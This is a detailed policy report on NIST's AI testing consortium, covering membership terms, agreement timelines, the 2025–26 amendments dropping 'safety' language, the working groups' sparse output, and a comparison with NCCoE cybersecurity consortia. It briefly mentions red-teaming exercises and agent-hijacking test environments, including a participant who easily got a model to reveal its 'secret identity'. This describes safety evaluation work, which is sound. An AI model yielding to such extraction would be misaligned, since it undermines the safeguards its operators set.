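The members' labor could be worth far more than their fees. If all 290 contributed as much staff time as the active firm in the example, their work would be worth about $10 million a year, as much as the center's allocation, but if they all did the minimum, it would be worth about $870,000. Both figures use hypothetical hours and don't measure how useful the work would be to NIST. Still, they show that the arrangement depends on effort NIST can't require, and that the number of members is a poor guide to how much effort NIST is getting.

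### Who has reason to join

A firm that sells private test sets has the most to lose, because the agreement gives it no income from anything it helps create. It can protect itself by contributing methods and advice instead of questions, but then NIST doesn't get what it most needs from such a firm. Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deceptive behavior, joined despite these risks, and NIST (2024) listed it among the first members.

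The terms suit MLCommons much better. It makes benchmarks and wants as many people as possible to use them, so it loses little by putting joint work in the public domain. It had also formed a working group on AI safety in November 2023, just as NIST was inviting applications, so it could contribute work it was doing anyway.

NIST's name was probably a large part of the attraction for companies that sell AI security products. One such company, Robust Intelligence (2024), published an announcement on launch day in which its chief technology officer said the company was proud to contribute. A company can get this benefit for only $1,000 a year and without doing much work. The stricter publicity rules of 2026 have reduced the benefit, so NIST may lose some members who would not have contributed much.

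Universities have reasons both to join and to hesitate. Their researchers get to see problems and data that companies rarely show to outsiders, and most would willingly give away a testing method. The embargo is harder to accept because doctoral students have deadlines for publishing and can't wait indefinitely for NIST. There is also no money to pay the students, so the university has to use other funds or volunteer a professor's time. University lawyers may also need time to review the agreement. According to the Grainger College of Engineering's *Information and Intelligence Group announces participation in Department of Commerce consortium*, the University of Illinois first joined as a provisional member. The AFL-CIO's technology institute had the same status on NIST's first list.

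Large developers gain the most relative to what they give up. Amazon, Anthropic and Apple were all on that list, and for companies of their size neither the fee nor a few researchers' time is a serious expense. Nor do they make their money from patents on testing methods. They care a great deal about which tests customers and governments will apply to their models, and membership gives them a say in that while the methods are still in draft. The agreement also lets them take part without providing a model.

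## How quickly members could join and how terms were changed

Organizations that accepted these terms had to apply to join. NIST took applications for about two and a half months in the winter of 2023–24 and then not again until May 2026. It announced more than 200 members 98 days after it first invited applications, and it could move this quickly because it offered everyone the same text. The shared text also let NIST later change the terms for all members at once, and it has used that power to move the consortium away from the language of safety.

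### From the notice to a signature

On November 2, 2023, NIST published a notice about the consortium in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In a press release the same day, it asked for letters of interest by December 2 and announced a workshop for possible members on November 17. The notice set no deadline, and in it NIST promised to accept letters "on an ongoing basis", so an applicant who read only the notice could reasonably have waited. NIST counted the letters that arrived by January 15, 2024, and seems to have stopped accepting them then.

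NIST estimates that an applicant needs about five minutes to complete the current form for the letter, including reading the instructions and gathering the information. The form asks which staff will regularly take part, but an applicant that has not chosen a team can type "UNKNOWN".

NIST selects among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. But that rule can't fully explain who got in, because NIST received more than 600 letters and the consortium has never had much more than 290 members. NIST told applicants it would notify them whether it had selected them, so it turned some away or expected to. Others probably lost interest after they or their lawyers read the agreement. The published figures don't separate the two groups.

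NIST also screens applicants before inviting them to sign. In the July 2026 answers to members' questions, NIST says it checks every applicant under "internal processes and procedures" but gives no criteria. The 2023 notice did not mention this screening. Organizations outside the United States may apply, but individuals may not, so an independent researcher can apply only through an employer or her own company.

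An applicant that passes receives the agreement. Someone with legal authority to bind the organization must sign it, and it must name everyone who will take part, including the principal investigator, who leads the member's research.

### Provisional members and bodies that can't sign

NIST marked five of the organizations on its first list as provisional members: the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. The list doesn't define the term. Most likely, NIST had accepted these organizations but they had not yet completed the agreement. Provisional status would have let NIST include them in the launch-day announcement anyway.

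The later member list fits that explanation. NIST's October 2026 update includes the Coalition for Health AI and Thomson Reuters without the provisional label, and omits the other three. The University of Illinois, also a provisional member at first, was missing from the first list but is on the later one.

Bodies that can't sign a CRADA, such as other federal agencies, need a separate agreement, which NIST offers at its discretion. The first list included the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. The October 2026 list has a separate heading for the US government, which contains only the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

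State governments can sign CRADAs unless their own laws rule out some of the clauses. A California agency and a Kansas agency were on the first list, but only the Kansas agency is on the latest one.

### How the membership grew

| Date | Members | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2023 | None | Open |
| February 8, 2024 | More than 200 | Closed |
| June 11, 2024 | More than 280 | Closed |
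| December 7, 2024 | More than 290 | Closed |
| May 29, 2026 | No current count | Reopened |
| October 20, 2026 | About 190 on NIST's list | Open, with periodic reviews |

The first list had 225 entries, one of them a duplicate. By June, the consortium had more than 280 members, according to *AI Innovation Lab*, a slide presentation by NIST's chief AI advisor (Tabassi, 2024). Only about ten more joined over the next six months.

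NIST therefore took 98 days to admit the quickest three-quarters of its eventual members. Since it was no longer accepting new letters, most of those that joined after the launch must have been waiting since the winter. An organization that applied in November 2023 and joined the following June waited seven months.

NIST handled many agreements quickly. Its template dates from December 2023, so it completed most of them in about ten weeks, a period that included the Christmas holidays.

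### How long a negotiated agreement takes

More people handle an ordinary CRADA. Under the procedure that NIST published in 2008, a company first had to find a NIST scientist who wanted to work with it. The two sides wrote a statement of work, and the scientist sent it with an approval memo up through the laboratory's management. The statement reached the office that handled the agreement itself only after the managers had approved it.

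The best published comparison of signing times is more than thirty years old. GAO's *Opportunities to Improve DOE's CRADAs* (1994) covers agreements with a single partner in fiscal years 1991 and 1992. NIST's laboratory in Maryland took about a month and a half to put one into effect. An Army laboratory took three months, and four contractor-run Energy Department laboratories averaged seven and a half months.

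Much of the difference came from the approval process. NIST and the Army let laboratory managers choose partners and draw on their ordinary research budgets. The Energy Department made most of its choices at headquarters, through funding competitions. The law also required it to review two documents for each agreement at a contractor-run laboratory, with up to 90 days for the first and 30 for the second.

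By this measure, the consortium was not especially quick for any one member. An organization that applied on December 2, 2023, and appeared on the February 8 list had waited up to 68 days, while NIST's laboratory used to need only about 45 days for an individually negotiated agreement. GAO may have started counting at a different point, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that a single applicant saved time.

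The advantage was that NIST could handle many agreements at once. GAO found that NIST put 142 CRADAs into effect in 1991 and 1992 combined. At that pace, 225 agreements would have taken more than three years. NIST may well work faster now, and a few names on the first list had probably not signed yet, but neither comes close to explaining the difference.

More recent evidence also suggests that standard wording saves time. Sandia National Laboratories, part of the Energy Department, has piloted a "master scope of work" for low-risk projects, so staff don't have to get each project description approved from scratch. R&D World, a trade magazine, reports that Sandia completed 78 percent of CRADAs in the pilot within 30 days. At NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, lawyers have approved the CRADA template's wording in advance, so they only need to review each new agreement quickly.

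GAO's *Improved Performance Planning Could Strengthen Technology Transfer* (2021) cites a 2015 commission on the Energy Department's laboratories, which found that complex contract terms and long negotiation and approval times could be significant barriers to partnerships.

### Why one text is faster, and what NIST gave up

If each of 225 members had asked to change only two clauses, NIST's lawyers would have had 450 requests to settle. Many of those requests would also have affected other members. For example, if one company kept an option on an exclusive license to joint inventions, NIST could not promise everyone else free use of them. Consortium members who share results need common terms on ownership and publication, so NIST could not have negotiated those terms separately with each member, even with unlimited time.

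Members have to accept terms written for someone else. A company that needs the usual option to license joint inventions has to either negotiate a separate CRADA or stay out of the consortium.

NIST also gave up a check on its partners' commitment, which a five-minute form can't show. According to GAO, NIST and the Army used to consider four things before agreeing to a CRADA: whether the project would add to the laboratory's knowledge, whether the partner was committed to a substantial share of the work, whether the laboratory had the resources, and whether its scientists had the right skills. NIST saved time partly by leaving open what each member would do, and predictably ended up with a large membership on paper.

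### Signing is not the same as starting work

After signing, a member still can't assign a new colleague to consortium work until NIST returns an amendment naming that person. This wait grew longer in the summer of 2026.

NIST was then sending every existing member a separate amendment with the consortium's new terms, and it told members that it would issue amendments for new team members only after finishing that round. The start date of a biologist hired for the chemical and biological security group therefore depended partly on paperwork for other organizations.

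Small errors could also cause delays. NIST told members to ask for a corrected draft, rather than sign, if an amendment named the wrong principal investigator. A member that had changed its name had to say whether it had merged with another company or only rebranded, and supply documents where relevant.

These checks are reasonable for one organization, since NIST needs to know who has access to confidential material and who has accepted the rules on inventions. With hundreds of members, though, the checks add up, and a fixed text doesn't shorten them because the names differ in every agreement.

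### Twenty-eight months without new applications

When the members first met in person in December 2024, NIST said the consortium was closed to new members and that it expected to open a new application process in 2025, but it did not do so that year. In June 2025 its website still said it was not taking letters. The current application page dates from December 19, 2025, which suggests NIST was preparing to reopen by then, but the new Federal Register notice did not appear until May 29, 2026.

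That day came 865 days after January 15, 2024. An AI company founded in the spring of 2024 had missed the fast first round and could not apply until it was about two years old. The most capable models changed several times in those two years, so the closure probably deprived NIST of some of the expertise it most needed.

In its notice, NIST (2026) invites letters at any time and promises regular reviews, "likely occurring biannually". The first review was to begin within 60 days. The application page gives its start as June 2026, two months before NIST expected the consortium's work to resume.

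This is better than admitting no new members, but it is still slow. An organization that applies just after a review may wait six months for NIST to consider its letter, and must then pass the screening and sign the agreement. If NIST keeps to the schedule, the next review should begin around the end of 2026. NIST updated both the application page and the member list on October 20, but neither shows how many organizations it admitted in the first review or whether the new task groups have met.

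### Changing everyone's terms at once

The consortium agreement lets NIST amend the terms if it offers every member the same change. A member can't keep the old terms or negotiate an exception, and one that refuses the change can lose its membership.

Members have no vote on changes to the agreement and can only sign or leave. This is practical, because if each member could accept or reject every change, NIST would soon have dozens of versions of the agreement and would have to work out which rules on publication or inventions applied whenever two members worked together. The disadvantage is that members may join for one purpose and later find that the consortium has another.

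NIST has revised the agreement at least twice. The first revision, which Wired reported on in early 2025, soon after the change of administration, removed phrases such as "AI safety" and "AI fairness".

NIST's public lists of the expertise it wants from members show the same change. The 2023 notice lists 17 fields, and the October 2026 application page lists 11. NIST removed seven: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, which study how people and technology affect each other. It added one, security vulnerabilities. The other ten are much the same, except that NIST now writes "super intelligence" for AI.

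The removal of red-teaming from the list is surprising, because the testing center does a lot of it and regards it as security work. NIST may think "security vulnerabilities" covers it. If so, the shorter list doesn't reliably show which work has stopped.

The second revision followed the notice of May 29, 2026. The notice says existing members "may be asked" to sign an amendment, while NIST's press release of the same day says they must. By the end of July NIST had sent drafts to all original members whose agreements were still active.

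### The government's reasons and the objections

NIST said the new name and wider goals were a step toward carrying out its strategy for American technology leadership, which aims to work with US industry to move new technologies from development to adoption faster. It also said that the AI Action Plan, which the administration issued in July 2025, had "mandated" the consortium's new work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* instead describes the plan as a set of policy suggestions that included a recommendation about the consortium. The difference matters little in practice, because an agency would find it hard to ignore a recommendation from its own administration.

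The change of priorities is clearest in a sentence that NIST used twice. In 2023 it wrote that it was expanding its work on AI measurement to manage the risks of AI, help protect the public and the planet, reduce uncertainty in the market, and encourage "even more extraordinary" innovations. In the 2026 press release, NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, used almost the same sentence but kept only the last of these reasons.

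News coverage focused on the removal of "safety" from the consortium's name. The National (2026) began its report with the change, and FedScoop saw the new scope as part of a trend away from safety that had begun when the testing center was renamed a year earlier.

The list of task groups is more mixed. One group will study how to evaluate AI in relation to chemical and biological security, long a central concern of AI safety research. Another, whose name begins with the word "bias", will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. NIST has kept a good deal of the safety work that it can present as security or reliability work. The clearest losses are in work on fairness and AI's effects on society, which is harder to present that way.

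FedScoop's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that outsiders couldn't tell what the consortium had been doing because NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too strong, since NIST did publish a few paragraphs summarizing the December 2024 meeting. But that is not much for an organization of that size, and without better records outsiders can't tell which projects the amendments ended and which had already stopped. The publicity rules also prevent a member that signed reluctantly from freely explaining why.

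### Who is still a member

The October 2026 list has about 190 entries, including a few organizations that appear twice. That is about 100 fewer than the number of members NIST reported in December 2024, and NIST gives no reason for the drop. About 135 of the 225 entries on the first list have a counterpart on the 2026 list.

Protest at the amendments doesn't explain very well which members left and which stayed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, have left, but so have Accenture, Bank of America, Databricks, Visa and Wells Fargo, which had no obvious reason to object to a focus on innovation and adoption. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI, which might be expected to object to the removal of "fairness", are still members.

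Much of the drop probably has more mundane causes. NIST sent the amendment only to members with active agreements, which implies that some had already lapsed. Some companies have merged, and others may not have returned their paperwork by October. After a year and a half with little visible activity, some members may also have decided that the consortium was no longer worth the staff time.

The large AI developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the first member list and are still on the latest one. The latest list also includes organizations that were not there at the launch, such as Boeing, Lockheed Martin, the University of Pennsylvania and SpaceXAI, which does business as xAI. It does not show when they joined, so some of them may have joined in 2024.

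## What the members' work contributed to testing

When NIST set up the consortium, it promised benchmarks, places to run tests and guidance on red-teaming. There is little public evidence of what members went on to do, only NIST's summary of one meeting, a few sets of slides, the acknowledgments in NIST's guidance and some remarks by members. This evidence shows that members gave NIST advice. They may also have helped to develop testing methods, but NIST credits other people for the methods it has published. There is little sign that the consortium produced test materials, and it almost certainly did not test any commercial models.

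### What the working groups were to deliver

NIST presented its plans at the workshop for possible members in November 2023. According to its slides, *A USAISI Workshop*, working groups would do research together, evaluate "test systems and prototypes", write guidelines and protocols, and create benchmarks for AI capabilities, especially harmful ones. They would also provide testing environments. These are computer systems, such as a simulated company network, where a model can attempt a dangerous task without hurting anyone. When the consortium launched three months later, NIST called it the "largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date", according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*.

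NIST first proposed four groups, for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluation, and society and technology. By June 2024 it had dropped the society and technology group, made red-teaming a separate group, and added one for safety and security, according to Tabassi's slides from that month. She did not assign products to the five groups, but their names match tasks that Biden's 2023 executive order gave NIST.

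| Working group | Matching task for NIST |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | A companion to the AI Risk Management Framework |
| Synthetic content | Guidance on labeling, detecting and authenticating AI-made content |
| Capability evaluations | Benchmarks and testing environments |
| Red-teaming | Guidelines and procedures for red-teaming |
| Safety and security | Secure software practices for building AI models |

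The capability-evaluation and red-teaming groups could help testers most. A benchmark gives a tester tasks to run and a way to score the answers. A good red-teaming procedure specifies how to attack a model, how long to keep trying and what counts as success, so that two teams testing the same model can compare their results.

Members had little time to influence the first versions of NIST's guidance. The order gave NIST until July 26, 2024, to publish red-teaming guidelines, provide testing environments and start an effort to create benchmarks. That was 169 days after the consortium's launch. NIST released its drafts on generative AI and synthetic content on April 29, less than three months after the launch. Tabassi wrote that the working groups would "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order, which suggests that NIST's staff would write the guidance and members would improve it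 and put it into practice.

### Three presentations in December 2024

The best evidence of the members' work comes from their first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland. NIST dates the meeting to December 7, 2024, which was a Saturday. *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024), a post for a member company that audits AI systems, dates it to Tuesday, December 3, which seems more likely.

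Some members presented findings on a voluntary reporting template to go with NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI. Organizations would use the template to share how they had assessed and managed those risks, and customers could more easily compare developers that reported in the same format. Testers could record results on it, but would still need a test to produce them. NIST's summary doesn't link to the template, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it in a test.

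Members had also studied how to evaluate whether general-purpose AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. NIST said they had takeaways on capability assessment, evaluation methodology and threat modeling, which means working out who might carry out an attack, what they would need and which obstacles a model could help them overcome. Such findings could help a tester decide what to measure. NIST did not publish the findings with its summary, so outsiders can't tell whether they included a usable test or only a list of research questions. NIST described the work as "identifying paths to advance the science", which suggests research questions. No test is publicly known to have used the findings, though NIST issued guidance on the same subjects about six weeks later.

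The remaining presentation was an assessment of the challenges and next steps in preventing deliberate misuse, including of models "deployed as a service". People use these models through the developer's own servers, so the developer can filter requests and block abusive users, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model. NIST's summary doesn't link to this assessment either, and there is no known test based on it. The assessment may well have helped NIST choose its research priorities for 2025, but testing a safeguard requires a set of attacks and a rule for deciding when the safeguard has failed.

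NIST did not mention a finished benchmark, testing environment or red-teaming procedure. It described the three presentations as "several key developments", so members may have had other work to show. But the meeting's purpose was to review the consortium's first year, so NIST would have had good reason to mention a completed benchmark. The omission is modest evidence that the capability-evaluation group had not finished one by then.

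### Who gets the credit for NIST's methods

NIST's publications could contain members' work even if the consortium published nothing itself. Three cover the same subjects as working groups: AI 600-1 on generative AI, AI 100-4 on synthetic content and AI 800-1 on misuse.

NIST published AI 600-1, the companion guide for generative AI, as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It covers twelve risks, from confident false statements to help with weapons, and suggests actions for managing them. NIST thanked "the community", its Generative AI Public Working Group, and eight named staff members and guest researchers. NIST mentioned the consortium only in a general paragraph about its work on AI.

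The public working group was a separate body that NIST had started in June 2023, five months before it announced the consortium. It met through a virtual workspace and discussed pre-release model testing, governance, tracing where content comes from, and disclosing incidents.

The public working group also contributed to *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4; Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), an overview of ways to label and detect AI-made content. NIST planned to draw on the group's work and on answers to a public request for information, according to its *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. NIST's publication record lists six authors. In the April draft, NIST thanked the community, its own staff and guest researchers. Adobe, several trade associations and a few individuals then sent comments, which NIST listed on its website.

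AI 800-1 matters more for testing because it covers how developers should measure and reduce the risk of people misusing their models. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), lists the US AI Safety Institute as its author and does not credit the consortium on its opening pages. A separate NIST announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credits comments on the first draft from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. NIST has also said the public working group supported this assignment.

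Members may still have contributed. NIST told the 2023 workshop that it had based its approach to the consortium on its experience with the public working group, and some of the same people may have taken part in both. NIST staff could also have heard a member's idea in a meeting and used it in a document without credit. But AI 600-1 and the first draft of AI 100-4 came out so early that NIST must have relied mostly on work that predated the consortium.

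The members' work more plausibly contributed to the second draft of AI 800-1, which NIST published on January 15, 2025. The draft added a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The appendix covers threat scenarios, capability evaluation and evaluation design, almost the same subjects that members had presented in December.

Much of the appendix is practical. For example, it explains how to run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model's help and others attempt it without. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps. NIST advises testers to choose participants whose skills match those of the attackers that worry them, and to stop the groups from sharing information. It also recommends studying the best performers separately, since a model might help a few people a great deal while barely changing the average.

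Another method in the appendix avoids repeating an expensive laboratory study for every model. Suppose a laboratory study has found that model A gives real help with making a virus. If model B does much worse than A on questions about fixing laboratory problems, its developer might conclude that B presents a manageable risk. This works only if the questions predict performance in a laboratory, and only if B is far enough behind A, because B could be less dangerous than A and still be unsafe.

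Members could have helped with any of this, but the overlap in subjects is weak evidence that they did. Almost any guide to testing for chemical and biological risks would cover threats, capabilities and study design. The institute could also draw on its own pilot studies with its British counterpart, in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they had access to programming tools and biology software. It is therefore unclear whether the consortium contributed to NIST's testing methods.

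### Advice that needed no agreement

NIST also gets advice from outsiders who have not signed a CRADA. It can publish a request for information, which is a list of questions that anyone may answer, or invite comments on a draft. It did both while the consortium was active, sometimes on the same subjects.

In October 2024, for example, the institute published NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), which asked how people should develop and use specialized models for chemistry and biology. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, responded that researchers had done very little threat modeling on what happens when someone combines several models. For instance, a general-purpose model that can reason and use software might make a specialized biology model more useful to an attacker. The forum recommended including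 experts in threat modeling exercises, especially those with laboratory experience or scientific training. It also recommended safety evaluations of how the models interact.

This is much the same kind of help that members offered at the December meeting, except that anyone can read it. The forum could offer it without signing an agreement with NIST or waiting for NIST to publish collective results.

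A later request, about the security of AI agents, drew a bigger response. NIST told its advisers that the testing center had received about 400 submissions by March 2026, more than the number of members the consortium has ever had. The center also held a workshop on how to classify the ways agents use software tools.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) belonged to the consortium but still sent NIST public comments on AI 800-1, in which it mentioned its membership. It may also have raised the same points in a working group. Public comments are useful to an advocacy organization because its supporters can read them and later check whether NIST changed the draft.

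The evidence clearly shows that members gave advice, but this is a weak argument for having a consortium. The agreement would be worth more to a testing agency if it brought in things that people can't put in a public letter, such as private test questions or the results of joint experiments. Long-running discussion, which a one-time request for information does not provide, may also be useful. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who attended the December meeting for BABL AI, praised the consortium for giving outside organizations "a persistent space" to work on evaluation.

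### Test materials

NIST had good precedents for a consortium that makes test materials. At the 2023 workshop it pointed to its Genome in a Bottle Consortium, which provides thoroughly studied human genomes as benchmarks. A laboratory can sequence one of these genomes and check its results against the known answer. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a set of tasks with carefully verified answers, which testers could use to see whether their methods work.

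There is no public example of such a set from the AI consortium. The closest thing to evidence is the table in NIST's March 2026 briefing. There, NIST listed private benchmarks among the benefits of CRADAs and a related type of agreement. It named partners including METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that work on testing AI models, and added "290+ organizations via the AI Consortium CRADA".

NIST put all these partners in one row, so outsiders can't tell who supplied the benchmarks or whether any came from a consortium member. The benchmarks may all have come from the partners NIST named individually. But the agreement allows members to share proprietary material, so a member could have supplied one privately.

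The center made some of its most important materials itself. NIST told its advisers that the staff had built the simulated office for testing agent hijacking "from scratch" and released an improved version of the code for others to use. The center had also drafted guidelines on automated evaluations (AI 800-2) and published documents on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. These closely match the subject of the old capability-evaluation group. NIST presented them as the center's own work and did not say whether members had helped. It mentioned a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future plans.

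### Completed tests of models

The evidence most clearly suggests that members did not test commercial models for NIST. The approved text that members may use in public rules out evaluations of commercial products under the consortium. The division of work was already similar in 2024. At the June presentation where Tabassi described the working groups, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, listed direct testing of the most advanced models as a new government capability and described the consortium as support for the institute.

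The working groups may still have run smaller tests. In 2023 NIST planned for them to evaluate test systems and prototypes, and a group developing a red-teaming method would naturally try it on a model. No results of such tests are public, so it is impossible to say whether they took place.

NIST ran at least one red-teaming exercise with outside volunteers, through its program for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized it. *Red Teaming*, a participant's short note on a Williams College website, describes an online round that ended on October 9, with an in-person round to follow later that month for some of the volunteers. The participant found it very easy to get a model to reveal its "secret identity". The participant does not mention the consortium, so without other evidence the exercise can't count as the red-teaming group's work. But it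 does show that NIST could find people to attack a model without asking each of their employers to sign a CRADA.

NIST has also arranged to buy this kind of work. Signature Science, a scientific contractor, announced that the testing center had selected it for a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for future paid orders. The services include red-teaming by threat experts, who act as attackers and check whether a model gives out information that could harm people, livestock or crops, and whether that information is accurate. The selection suggests that the center did not expect to get all the specialized red-teaming it needed for free, though it does not prove that members had failed to provide such help.

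### Why the record is so thin

NIST published a summary of the December 2024 meeting but nothing comparable on the five working groups' regular work. This largely supports the complaint in FedScoop about missing records. There are no public lists of completed projects, so an outsider cannot tell whether a group met every week or barely at all.

There is a good explanation for some of the lack of published work. In the appendix to AI 800-1, NIST advises organizations to think carefully before sharing detailed threat scenarios, newly discovered routes to causing harm, or information about particular pathogens. A working group that followed this advice would not publish its most useful findings or its good test questions. In these areas, the lack of publications is very weak evidence about how much members did.

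Secrecy explains the missing red-teaming procedures less well. NIST's task was to publish guidelines, and a general red-teaming procedure need not reveal anything dangerous. Secrecy doesn't explain the missing reporting template well either, since a form for sharing information is of little use if nobody can see it. If the groups had finished these products, NIST would probably have released them. But they may have been nearly ready when the new administration changed the consortium's priorities in early 2025, in which case they never reached testers.

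Members' own accounts give little detail about what their work contributed to testing. Blili-Hamelin said he was "in awe of the phenomenal work" of NIST's staff and that the meeting had left him hopeful. Werner adds that members shared lessons with NIST's staff and discussed what to do next about the risks of advanced AI. Neither names a test, dataset or document that the working groups produced. The account is a company's publicity for its own participation, and the company would probably have mentioned a concrete achievement if there were one it could share.

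Detailed criticism from members is also scarce, but given the publicity rules, this doesn't mean that they are satisfied.

### What the 2026 task groups could produce

The six task groups that NIST set up in May 2026 have clearer assignments than the old working groups. NIST's descriptions are specific enough to suggest how each group could help testers.

| Task group | Planned work | Possible use in testing |
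|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its requirements | A shared method |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A tool kit for assessing risks and impacts | A method, perhaps with test materials |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked list of gaps and open questions | Advice on research |
| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Solutions to problems such as data leaks and faulty reasoning | Possibly methods or test materials |
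| Documentation cards | Templates for describing data, models, systems and tests | A standard way to record tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Sharing insights on new ways to evaluate AI | Advice, perhaps methods |

The annotation group has one of the most practical assignments, because its tool kit is for ARIA, a program that already runs tests. Annotators usually label examples by hand. After a red-teaming exercise, for instance, they read the conversations and mark which answers were harmful. If they often disagree about the same answers, the final score is unreliable. Clear labeling rules would help any tester who uses human judges.

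The groups on testing standards and documentation start with an advantage because NIST had already begun both projects. In March 2025 it announced a pilot for "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it develops with public input and then submits to the private bodies that write standards. A year later it had released outlines on both topics. It has also written a fuller draft on documentation, with templates for describing datasets and models. Members could improve these drafts by trying them on their own systems and reporting which questions they couldn't answer. But because the work predates the groups, it will be hard to tell what members added unless NIST records who contributed what.

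A documentation card can make a test easier to check, though it can't show whether a model is dangerous. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model solved 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and a second reports that the same model solved 65 percent. The second laboratory may have allowed ten attempts at each task instead of one, or given the model better tools. A good card would record such details, so readers wouldn't mistake a difference in testing for a difference in ability.

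According to NIST, the group on bias and limitations will work toward tools that let intelligence analysts use language models confidently. Tests for leaks of sensitive information or for resistance to attack could also be useful elsewhere if NIST and its intelligence partner release them.

The evaluation-methods group will decide which problems deserve attention, which is useful, but someone else will have to build the tests. The revived chemical and biological security group's task is to share insights. If its members only exchange views, they will give NIST the same kind of help as in 2024. They could help testers more by writing and checking new questions together, or by running the same uplift study in several laboratories.

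## What unfunded consortia in cybersecurity have produced

NIST has run other unpaid consortia that produced more than advice. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) also works with companies under CRADAs, with the same ban on paying them and much of the same wording. In one project, 24 companies lent products for 19 working security systems, and NIST published instructions for reproducing the systems. However, NIST pays a contractor to do much of the NCCoE's work. Vendors also join to show that their products work, whereas testing an AI model may show that it is dangerous.

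### From a notice to a practice guide

NIST founded the NCCoE in 2012 with the State of Maryland and Montgomery County. The center shows businesses how to solve common security problems with products they can already buy.

Each project begins with a notice in the Federal Register that describes one system NIST wants to build and lists the parts it needs. A company replies with a letter listing the parts it can supply. According to the NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us*, a page for prospective partners, NIST considers the letters in order of arrival and checks that each offer meets the project's technical requirements. It stops when it has enough companies for each part. The AI consortium also takes applicants in order of arrival, but it has no list of needed parts.

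After signing a CRADA, a company lends its product to the project. Under the NCCoE's template, the company provides the necessary licenses, installs the product, helps connect it to the other companies' products and trains NIST's staff to use it. NIST provides the laboratory, the servers and staff support. The company keeps ownership of the product and gets it back at the end. The CRADA also overrides the company's standard software license, so NIST doesn't have to negotiate a separate license for each product.

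Members of NCCoE consortia, like members of the AI consortium, promise only reasonable efforts. But the NCCoE's template also specifies the result, a public guide with practical steps for building the system, so outsiders can easily tell whether a project has finished.

### Nineteen systems built from borrowed products

The NCCoE's zero trust project shows what this procedure can produce. Many older networks check people when they enter and then largely trust them. A zero trust network checks every request for a file or program, including who is asking and whether their device is secure, and keeps checking during the session. For example, it can cut off a laptop whose security software stops working.

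NIST invited companies to join in October 2020. Its Federal Register notice (2020) listed the parts of such a network, from the software that decides whether to allow a request to the tools that protect laptops and phones. NIST accepted only products already on the market.

The finished guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), describes what the 24 partner companies lent. They included Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and smaller security firms. One of the first systems combined products from ten of them. Okta and Ivanti supplied the software that decided who could get in, Zimperium the protection for phones, and DigiCert the digital certificates that devices use to prove their identity.

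The NCCoE set up four imitation companies in its laboratory, each with its own network. It also simulated a branch office and a coffee shop to test what happened when an employee connected from outside. The team first built three fairly simple systems, then three that also protected data in the cloud, and then 13 more advanced ones.

The team wrote 57 scenarios to test the systems. In one, a thief tries to get in with a stolen password. In another, a user's device becomes insecure during a session, and the system should end the session. The team left many of the scenarios out of the first two rounds but included all of them in the last. It also used a product from Mandiant that imitates attackers. NIST published detailed results and build instructions for each system.

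The first draft of the guide in NIST's publication history dates from August 2022, almost 22 months after the notice. NIST released four more drafts before publishing the final version on June 10, 2025, more than four and a half years after the notice. By then Microsoft had renamed some of the products in the laboratory, and part of VMware had changed owners twice. A guide to designing networks can still be useful after such changes, but a report on an AI model published four years late would describe a model that few people still used.

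The team also had to work with whatever the companies offered. One system relied on Zscaler's software to control access, but no partner had a full endpoint protection product (software that defends individual devices) that worked with it. A buyer could have ordered one, but the team built the system without it, so the system could not automatically repair an insecure laptop.

### The paid staff behind the unpaid vendors

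The guide lists the people who did the work as authors: five from NIST, ten from MITRE, two from consulting firms and more than 70 from the vendors. NIST's guidance on AI, by contrast, does not name consortium members as authors.

NIST paid for MITRE's staff. In 2014 it hired MITRE to run a research center that supports the NCCoE with engineering, daily operations and facilities management. The first tasks were worth about $29 million. By March 2025 NIST had committed about $230 million under the contract, according to HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract DOCSB134114CQ0010*, a record compiled from federal data. That is about $22 million a year for all the NCCoE's projects, more than twice what the AI testing center is allocated. MITRE (2024) announced that NIST had renewed the contract through 2029.

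MITRE received $3.4 million under one order of the contract to manage the NCCoE's facilities for a year, according to Govly's *Support Services Contract for NCCOE Facilities Management Awarded to MITRE*. That is almost 12 times the maximum the AI consortium could collect in annual fees.

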